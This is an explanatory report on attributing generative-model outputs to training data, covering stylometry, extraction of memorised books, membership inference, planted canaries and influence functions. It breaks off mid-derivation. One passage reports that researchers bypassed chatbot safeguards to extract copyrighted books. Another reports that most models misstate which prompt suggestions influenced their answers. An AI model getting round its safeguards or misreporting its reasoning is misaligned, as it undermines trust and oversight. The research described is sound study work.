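# How reliably can the output of a generative model be attributed to particular training sources?

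## What it means to attribute an output to a source

Training data attribution covers any method that assigns responsibility for a generative model's output to parts of its training data. Generative models are programs that learn from a very large collection of examples to produce text, images or music. People whose work is in that collection may want credit or payment for what the model produces. A developer whose model gives dangerous advice may want to know which examples led to this. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has been used for decades to answer the related question of who wrote a given text. Its practitioners have dealt with writers who disguised themselves and have had to defend their conclusions in court, so their record is a useful comparison for the younger field.

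*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks every attribution into a behaviour to explain, a training entity that gets the credit, and a measure of the entity's influence on the behaviour. The entity may be as small as one token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a whole domain of text. People who say that an output "comes from" somebody's work usually don't specify any of these three things.

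### Four claims about one paragraph

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well language models imitate well-known authors, including the South Korean novelist and Nobel laureate Han Kang. They bought her books in English, cut them into short excerpts and used these to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued training the finished model on this smaller, chosen set of examples. They held back one passage of *The White Book*, in which a young woman gives birth alone in early winter and the baby dies. Then they gave the model a summary of that passage and asked for a version in Han Kang's style. In the model's version, a mother sterilises scissors in a rice bowl, ties the cord with thread from her sewing box and murmurs "Live, please live" to her baby, who dies.

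Someone who says that a generated paragraph comes from Han Kang may mean that it resembles her work, that her work was in the training set, that her work supports what the paragraph says, or that the paragraph would have been different without her work.

The resemblance is apparent, at least to trained readers. Readers from university writing programmes compared the fine-tuned models' excerpts with imitations by human writers. Across thirty authors, the odds that they picked the model's excerpt as closer in style were 8.16 times the odds that they picked the human's. Yet only one five-word phrase, 2.5% of the Han Kang paragraph, also occurs in her books. The figure is low partly because the researchers generated a new version whenever a model copied from the original passage. It is also somewhat unclear whom the paragraph resembles, because the same person translated all the books in the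 Han Kang set and presumably influenced their style.

Her other books were certainly in the training set, since the researchers put them there. Whether the held-back passage was is unknown, because GPT-4o's earlier training may have included *The White Book*. The passage is still a supporting document, meaning one that states or contains what appears in the output, whether or not it changed the model. It supports the winter birth, the scissors and the death, but not the rice bowl. The passage's content reached the output through the summary in the prompt.

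The last claim is that a document influenced the output, meaning that removing it from the training data would change the output or its probability. The direct check is a leave-one-out test, which retrains the model without one unit of the data to see what changes. Nobody did this for Han Kang. The nearest comparison is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which received twenty sample excerpts and a description of her style in its prompt and produced phrases such as "a winter morning thick with silence". Readers mostly preferred the human imitations to such prompted texts (an odds ratio of 0.16). The fine-tuned model had a different prompt as well as different training, so the comparison suggests that her books mattered but does not isolate their effect.

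The claims differ more clearly in simpler cases. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A web page that appeared after training can fully support that answer but cannot have caused it. If a thousand pages in the training set give the figure, removing any one of them will probably not change the answer, so every page fails the leave-one-out test. Yet the answer may well change if all thousand are removed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists such missed group effects among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out tests.

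A training passage can also influence an output without supporting it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a model's training data for the passages with the greatest estimated influence on its factual answers. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. They also trained the model for one extra step on a single sentence. Sentences that stated the fact outright raised the probability of the correct answer by little more than half as much as sentences picked by their influence method.

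Even when a model's output matches a text word for word, that text may not have been in the training set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected short sequences that their models could finish verbatim from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences, such as a run of counting, were predictable. Stricter deletion reduced the share to about 1%. Whether the 40% were "in the training set" depends on how close a copy must be to count.

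### How training mixes its sources

A language model is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start at random values. During training a program feeds in a stretch of text, and the formula yields a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how little probability fell on the token that really came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every parameter a small distance the opposite way:

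θ′ = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the old parameters, θ′ is the new ones, z is the text, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages over many texts. Image generators learn by the same kind of step but use a different loss, commonly one that measures how well the model removes noise from a picture.

Each text slightly changes parameters that every other text also changes, and the training procedure does not store these changes by author. No one can work out a text's share from its own training step alone, because the gradient depends on the current parameters and therefore on all the texts that came before. The same novel would change the model differently early in training than it would late in training.

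*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the first training stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 5.93 trillion tokens, or nearly 850 per parameter. A later stage used 100 billion tokens from 236 million documents, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A novelist with ten books of 80,000 words each would supply about a million tokens, or one part in six million of the first stage. This proportion doesn't hold for fine-tuning, where the last training steps use only the chosen author's text, which makes the Han Kang paragraph an unusually easy case.

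An output seems to draw on many training texts, with a few contributing far more than the rest. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scanned more than five million training sequences and found that, for most outputs, the 500 highest influence scores followed a power law, in which a few sequences score far above the rest and the scores then tail off with no sharp boundary. In an example from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), the top 5% of documents held only 20% of the total positive influence. Both papers rely on influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, so some of this spread may be noise in the estimates.

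Many chatbots also search the web or an archive while they answer, place the documents they find in the prompt, and cite them. These documents don't change the model's parameters, so the citations reveal nothing about the training set. Anyone can test whether an answer depends on a supplied document by removing it from the prompt and asking again. A model's own account of its sources is a poor guide, even when this test is easy to run. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) applies the removal test to answers that users had suggested in their questions. It counts a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present and at most once in four attempts without it. When asked what their answers depended on, nine of eleven leading models named the influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named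 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

### Authors and training sources as inference problems

Stylometry works because people reuse the same linguistic patterns from one text to the next. In authorship attribution the analyst picks the likeliest writer from several candidates. In authorship verification the question is whether one particular person wrote the text. Set beside training data attribution, the problem looks like this:

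| | Stylometry | Training data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The disputed text and texts by known authors | The output, and whatever access the developer allows to the model or its data |
| Candidates | People, from two or three suspects to anyone who could have written the text | Documents, images or whole bodies of work, sometimes hundreds of millions |
| Ground truth | Usually one writer | A comparison with a model that, as a rule, nobody has trained |
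| Motives to deceive | Writers hide their style or borrow someone else's | Developers may conceal what they used, and claimants may overstate their share |

Stylometry and training-data attribution differ most in how well their results can be checked against ground truth. A stylometrist can take a thousand letters by known writers, hide the names and count the mistakes. The equivalent check for a generative model is to retrain it without a particular source and see whether the output changes, which isn't feasible for single documents at the scale of the largest models. Even where retraining is feasible, the results are unstable. Sindlinger and colleagues note that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, so an output that changes after a document is removed might have changed anyway.

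Either side in a dispute over attribution could feasibly deceive the other. Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning sets that made a model complete a chosen passage verbatim, although the sets contained none of the passage's longer word sequences. A search of such a set for copied text would find nothing.

The Han Kang paragraph also shows that the two questions can have very different answers. GPT-4o wrote it and is its author in the ordinary sense, but the style points to Han Kang, who never saw it.

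### Candidates, base rates and the likelihood ratio

A false positive is an attribution to the wrong source. How often this happens depends heavily on the list of candidates. The true author is always on the list in a closed candidate set but may be missing from an open one, so a method for open sets must be able to detect when the author is missing (*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, 2025). A method that always names its best match will name the wrong person whenever the true author is absent. In *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019) found that a simple classifier was almost perfect on Victorian writers in a closed set, but that more robust methods were needed for an open set with many candidates.

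Attribution can also become less accurate as the number of candidate sources grows. Chang and colleagues tested whether TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method, could find training sentences that state a given fact. A method scores 1 if such a sentence ranks first, one half if it ranks second, and so on, averaged over many facts. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors for each fact and 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. Most of the drop came from particular choices in TRAK's design, and the researchers' own method scored 0.365 on the full set. Still, no one could have predicted TRAK's failure from the small test.

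Forensic scientists state the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. In the form that Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe, the prosecution's hypothesis Hp is that the candidate wrote the disputed document, the defence's hypothesis Hd is that the candidate did not, and E is the evidence:

LR = P(E given Hp) / P(E given Hd)

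A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect is the author than if someone else is. This is different from, and often much weaker than, saying that the odds are a thousand to one that the suspect is the author. Those odds also depend on the base rate, which is how probable the suspect was before anyone examined the style. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) states that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

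Suppose that 10,000 people, including the suspect, are equally likely to have written an anonymous letter, and that the suspect's writing shares a pattern with it. If the true author's writing is sure to show the pattern and one in 1,000 other people's shows it by chance, the match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the author by 1,000. The prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become 1,000 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about ten innocent people match along with the author, and the suspect is one of these eleven.

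With ten candidates instead of 10,000, the same evidence would give the suspect a 99% probability of being the writer. To reach 99% with 10,000 candidates, the ratio would have to be nearly a million. The case is weaker still in an open set, where the real writer may not be on the list. If there is an even chance of that, and outsiders match as rarely as the other candidates, the 9% drops to just under 5%.

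These calculations assume that the figure of 1,000 is correct. A method is calibrated if the strength it assigns to its evidence matches how often it is right at that strength. If a method gives 1,000 where the evidence warrants only 100, the suspect's true probability is about 1%. Barlow and colleagues explain that established verification methods need a separate correction, which analysts fit on pairs of texts whose authors they know. These pairs should resemble the case at hand, but texts comparable to something like a threatening letter may be rare.

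If exactly one of 236 million equally likely training documents were the source of an output, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of one document would give it only about one chance in 236,000 of being that source. It is seldom fair to assume a single source, though. The rule needs two hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and "this book was in the training set" can meet that condition once everyone agrees on what counts as a copy. But influence is a matter of degree and is spread over many documents at once, so a likelihood ratio for "the" source has no clear meaning.

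The base rate for membership may even favour the person who complains. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case against the AI company Anthropic, noted that the company had acquired at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen. Acquiring a book is not the same as training on it, but a novelist who finds her book among them starts with much better odds than one in 10,000, before anyone examines an output.

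## Matching outputs to training data and testing for membership

What that novelist can learn about her book depends on what the developer lets her see. If the training data is public, she can search it for her book. Otherwise, she can use the model and try to get it to reproduce the text. Even if it doesn't, it may assign her sentences higher probabilities than it would if it hadn't been trained on them, and she can test for that if she has access to its token probabilities.

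### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with all their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares each answer from these models with that data. The data for one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a program can find them in a few steps.

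For each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. A run cannot cross a sentence boundary or split a word, and the tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps roughly one run for every twenty tokens of the answer and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words, using the prompt and the answer as the query. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

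The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. If a phrase has five words that each make up 1% of all text, the product is one in ten billion, so the phrase would turn up about 460 times even if someone shuffled the 4.6 trillion tokens at random. If each word made up only 0.01% of text, shuffling would almost certainly never produce the phrase. Real sentences are far less random, and a stock phrase such as "at the end of the" would match a huge number of documents whether or not the model learned anything from them.

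Rare words in a match don't prove where the output came from, though. A famous quotation may contain several and still appear on thousands of pages, from which the tool picks ten at random. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but many other pages may contain that line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that a matched document caused the output or supports it.

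Exact search also misses lightly reworded sources. In computer code, a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does, and each new name cuts the match into short pieces that many other programs share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than fifteen tokens, it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source. For pictures, the corresponding search returns the most similar training image, and researchers can check that choice by removing the image and generating again.

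### Making a model recite a book

Few developers publish their training data. Outsiders can still look for memorisation, which means that a model has stored a training item well enough to reproduce it nearly verbatim. The usual method, extraction, gives the model a passage from a work and measures how probable the true continuation is. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, cut 200 books into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, with a new stretch every ten characters. They used the first 50 tokens of each stretch as the prompt. The probability of the other 50 is a product, in which t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and so on:

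p = P(t₅₁ given t₁…t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ given t₁…t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ given t₁…t₉₉)

Such products shrink fast, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's score is the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted continuation.

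Researchers tested fourteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several had certainly trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced a near-perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book.

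Commercial chatbots usually don't reveal token probabilities, and their developers train them not to recite books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems with thirteen books in August and September 2025. They supplied a few words from the opening of each book, repeatedly asked the model to continue, and compared the result with the book. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text immediately, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

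| Book | Model | Share recovered | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.8% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | under 0.4% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues |
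| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Grok 3 | 70.3% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *A Game of Thrones* | Grok 3 | 1.3% | Ahmed and colleagues |
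| *A Game of Thrones* | GPT-4.1 | 0% | Ahmed and colleagues |

The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because one adds up short passages, each from its own prompt, and the other counts the output of a single long run. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Most runs on commercial models recovered 10% of the book or less, although Claude produced over 94% of four books.

A low figure doesn't show that a book was absent from a model's training data. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Lengthening the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B could complete from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was certainly in Llama's training data, but the model can reproduce almost none of it.

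### Chance, prompts and other copies

A correct continuation is evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been unlikely to produce it without memorising the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested this on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one novel, the most predictable of the roughly 62,000 other passages had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated. Ahmed and colleagues likewise tried a novel from July 2025, and none of the four chatbots could continue even its opening.

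Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could complete text in four short passages of the book. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that presumably appeared elsewhere in its training data. Extraction can therefore show that some copy of a passage was in the training data, but not that this book was.

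How long a match has to be is disputed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other books. As in the Han Kang experiment, which two of them had also worked on, the researchers prompted the fine-tuned models with summaries of excerpts, this time from 81 further books, and had them generate 100 versions of each excerpt. They counted a word of the book as recovered if it fell in a run of five or more matching words in any version.

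Cooper, who also worked on both of the extraction studies above, rejects these headline figures in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter runs can match by coincidence. The summaries may also reveal the text. If a summary mentions that Frodo and Sam go down to the marsh, a capable model can easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the sentence. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues do subtract overlaps with the prompt, but only where five words in a row match. They also didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

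The researchers' own breakdown by length supports much of this objection. When the test books came from authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the recovered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. The researchers also report two controls for chance, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the text generated for those unrelated books. These controls can't measure how much a summary of the same passage reveals. Yet GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which neither luck nor a summary can plausibly explain. The memorisation is therefore real for some books, but the coverage figures overstate its extent. By the same standard, the five-word phrase that the Han Kang paragraph shares with her books is not evidence of memorisation.

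Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried to find out which copies the models had learned from. They searched two huge collections of web text for the longest passages that the models had reproduced. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages over 150 words were missing from the collections, so ordinary web pages could account for most of them. An exact search had failed to find about 90%, which seemed to point to complete pirated books. The models may still well have trained on pirated collections, since nearly all the test books appear in them.

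Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a direct comparison in place of a fixed minimum length. The tester collects N control texts that resemble the suspected one but that the model can't have seen, and gives every text the same extraction score. The result for the suspected text is:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

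A suspected text that beats all 999 controls gets a p-value of one in a thousand, meaning that an unseen text otherwise like the controls would do this well only once in a thousand times. The researchers tried the comparison on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data and completed unseen ones about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

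The same approach can detect memorisation of 50-token book passages in Llama 3.1 70B even when the model's probability of generating a passage is as low as 10⁻²⁷, so low that no one would ever see the model produce it. However, the conclusion depends entirely on how well the controls match the suspected text, and this dependence has been the main weakness of membership inference.

### Scoring membership

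Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training set, even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest score is the loss on the item, which is low when the model predicts the text well. But a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause has a low loss in almost any model, so the tester needs to know what loss to expect from a model that wasn't trained on the item.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, for this purpose. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random selection from one pool of texts. Some of them have seen any given text and others haven't, so the tester can estimate how its loss varies in each group. The score compares the two estimates with the loss in the model under suspicion:

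Λ = P(this loss given that the text was in training) / P(this loss given that it was not)

This score is the forensic likelihood ratio described earlier. The tester picks a threshold and labels every text that scores above it a member. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also produces more false positives. Carlini and colleagues argued that average accuracy hides this trade-off, and that researchers should report how many members a test catches while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members. A common overall measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

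Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers tried scores that need less of it on large language models, and several reported AUCs of around 0.8. They had typically taken members from before the end of the model's training and non-members from after it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that a program with no access to the model could separate such sets, in effect by detecting whether a text dated from before or after 2023. For example, an encyclopedia article that mentions an election in 2024 is clearly a non-member. Small differences in how researchers collected the two sets can also make them separable without the model. On properly matched texts, many of the scores that need less compute hardly beat guessing.

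Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, then tested whether LiRA would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters, each on a random selection of texts, so a text's date couldn't indicate whether it was in the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 with 128 reference models and a single pass over the data, which is common for large models. For one model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

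The test also did poorly on the texts it scored highest. One experiment used a pool of about 14 million texts, half of them members, and 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not members. At this threshold the false-positive rate is only about 0.004%, but the test identifies only about 0.01% of the members, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds of membership by just 2.5. A text with a 1% chance of being a member beforehand would then have a chance of about 2.4%.

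Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable and could flip if the model was trained on the same texts in a different order. The test did not find the passages that a model would reproduce. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 correctly identified texts with 90% probability would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Later work has not found membership tests to be much more reliable. The best existing test reached an AUC of 0.68 on *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark that matches members with non-members and checks the non-members against the training data. Curated mathematical texts were the easiest to detect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that when models were well protected against overfitting and members made up a realistic share of the candidates, a much smaller share of the items LiRA flagged as members were correct.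 The items LiRA flagged at the strictest thresholds also varied from run to run.

### Why one disputed book is harder

Even these error rates don't directly apply to a single disputed book. The novelist needs to know how often the test would flag her book if the developer had never used it. Measuring that directly would require training the same kind of model many times without the book, which outsiders can't do for a commercial system. The alternative is to run the test on comparable books that the model hasn't seen, but new novels differ from hers in date, and older ones may be in the training set.

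Partial copies also make membership tests less reliable. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. They imagine an auditor using such a test in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could reply by showing how often the test wrongly flags such items. A company could make the same reply to a novelist if long quotations from her book, or another edition of it, were available online.

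### Planting a marker

An author can avoid these problems by preparing before publication. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes doing this with a canary, a marker string that carries no useful information. Suppose the novelist writes 1,000 meaningless strings, picks one at random to hide on her web page, and keeps the other 999 secret. After the model is released, she ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each. If the developer never used her page, the string on her page is no different from the others, so it has exactly a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. She doesn't have to guess how a model that wasn't trained on her page would behave, because her random choice guarantees that the other 999 strings are matched controls.

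Ordinary texts can also serve as controls if the ones used to train the model are chosen at random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses intermediate versions of open models, which developers save during training. Texts used in training before the save are members, and texts from the same source used after it are non-members. This gives researchers a fair way to compare tests on open models, but it doesn't help an author whose opponent releases only the finished system.

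Publishers of maps and reference works have long planted fictitious entries to catch copyists, and *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea. The researchers worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to plant invented sequences in its training data. The method relies on many exact copies, up to 1,000, which developers may remove when they deduplicate their data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore changed a few tokens in each copy. Replacing four of every 100 tokens lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87 and made the copies much more likely to survive deduplication.

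Paraphrasing the page removes the exact wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes markers that steer the topic of a text, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. None of these methods can be used for books already in circulation.

### When the suspected picture is the model's own

Membership tests assume that an item comes either from the training set or from a source unrelated to the model. *MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, examines the case where the model itself generated the picture. A model tends to assign high probability to its own outputs as well as to its training pictures. The table shows how often ICAS, an existing membership test, correctly identified training-set members when the threshold allowed 1% false positives.

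| Image model | Members against unseen real pictures | Members against the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| RAR | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| LlamaGen | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31.5% | 0.0% |

Some of the figures for real pictures are much better than any in the language-model experiments, probably partly because of repetition. For the Stable Diffusion tests, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 50,000 steps on only 2,500 pictures, so each model was trained on each picture at least twenty times on average. Because the figures collapse in the last column, a positive result can't rule out that the model generated the picture. An illustrator might honestly submit a generated image that she found online under her name, and a dishonest claimant could generate one on purpose.

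Zhao and colleagues found a way to tell these pictures apart. Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture, which a separate component, the autoencoder, turns into pixels. A generated picture has already passed through the autoencoder, so compressing and restoring it changes it less than it would change a photograph. The researchers filter out the pictures that change little, then run the membership test on the rest. Their method separated members from the model's own outputs more than 99% of the time on all five models, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

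The method also worked on the hardest cases, 169 training pictures that RAR had memorised and could regenerate almost exactly. Existing tests distinguished the originals from the copies with AUCs of about 0.6, while the new method reached 0.975. But it needs access to the autoencoder, and it doesn't improve the membership test. For LlamaGen, the share of members that the test caught among unseen real pictures stayed at 17.2%.

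## Estimating influence from gradients

A membership test may show that a novel was in the training set, but not that it changed any particular output. Influence functions estimate how much a training example affected an output, without the retraining that a leave-one-out test requires. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much one observation changes an estimate. Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017, as Deng and colleagues recount.

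### Turning down one example

Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over N training examples. Call this average J(θ) and its lowest point θ*, and suppose for now that the model has only one parameter. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so J′(θ*) = 0.

Now reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε. The quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) − ε L(z, θ), where L is the loss on that example. Every example starts with a weight of 1/N, so ε = 1/N removes z completely. The lowest point moves as ε grows, but the slope there is always zero:

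J′(θ) − ε L′(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, shows how fast the lowest point moves:

dθ/dε = L′(z, θ*) / J″(θ*)

The parameter moves further if the loss on z has a steep slope. It moves less if the average loss curves sharply, because even a small move then raises the loss on the other examples considerably.

The last step is to see what this shift does to the query, which is the output that someone wants to explain. Let f(θ) be the loss on the query. By the chain rule, f changes by its own slope times the shift. With many parameters, the slopes become gradients and the curvature becomes the Hessian H, a square table that records how the slope for each parameter changes as each of the others moves. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of this table. For complete removal, the formula is:

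change in query loss ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The training gradient ∇L measures how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this gradient into the shift in parameters that would follow if z were removed, taking the other examples into account. The query gradient ∇f then converts the shift into a change in the query loss. The superscript T means that each entry of ∇f is multiplied by the matching entry of the shift and the products are added up. If the result is positive, removing z would raise the loss and make the output less probable, so z helped to produce it. Some papers use the opposite sign.

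### An example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number θ that should be close to all of them. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and its slope is θ − x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 3, and its curvature is 1 everywhere. The query is the number 5, whose loss at θ* is ½(3 − 5)² = 2.

Without the 6, the estimate is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The query loss becomes ½(1.5 − 5)² = 6.125, a rise of 4.125. In the influence formula, the slope of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, the curvature is 1, and the slope of the query loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The predicted shift is (1/3) × (−3) / 1 = −1, which would take the estimate from 3 to 2. The predicted rise in the query loss is (−2) × (−1) = 2.

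The prediction is too low for two reasons. First, the formula uses the curvature of all three examples, although removing one leaves only two thirds of it. Dividing the predicted shift of 1 by ⅔ gives the true shift of 1.5, which would bring the predicted rise to 3. Second, the formula treats the query loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as the estimate moves away from 5. The steepening adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, for a total of 4.125. Both errors become tiny with a million examples, because removing one example takes away only a millionth of the curvature and barely moves the estimate.

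| Removed | True new estimate | Predicted new estimate | True change in query loss | Predicted change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | +4.125 | +2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | −1.5 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.33 | −0.875 | −0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 4 | −1.5 | −2 |

The formula gets the direction and order right for single numbers but is less accurate for the pair. The predicted change for removing 1 and 2 together is the sum of their separate scores, but the true change is no larger than for removing 1 alone, because the estimate overshoots the query.

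### Where neural networks depart from the derivation

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the average loss, but developers usually stop before that point to save computing time or avoid overfitting.

The original formula also requires the minimum to be the only one. Suppose the three-number model had two parameters, a and b, and its estimate were their sum. Then a = 1 and b = 2 would fit just as well as a = 0 and b = 3, and which pair training finds would depend on where it started. The loss is flat between these pairs, so the Hessian, like zero, has no inverse. Modern neural networks have many equally good solutions of this kind, and at the point where training stops, the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined in such cases.

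Researchers therefore change the Hessian. They usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed in straight lines with the parameters. With the usual losses, this version never curves downwards. They then add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that none of it is zero:

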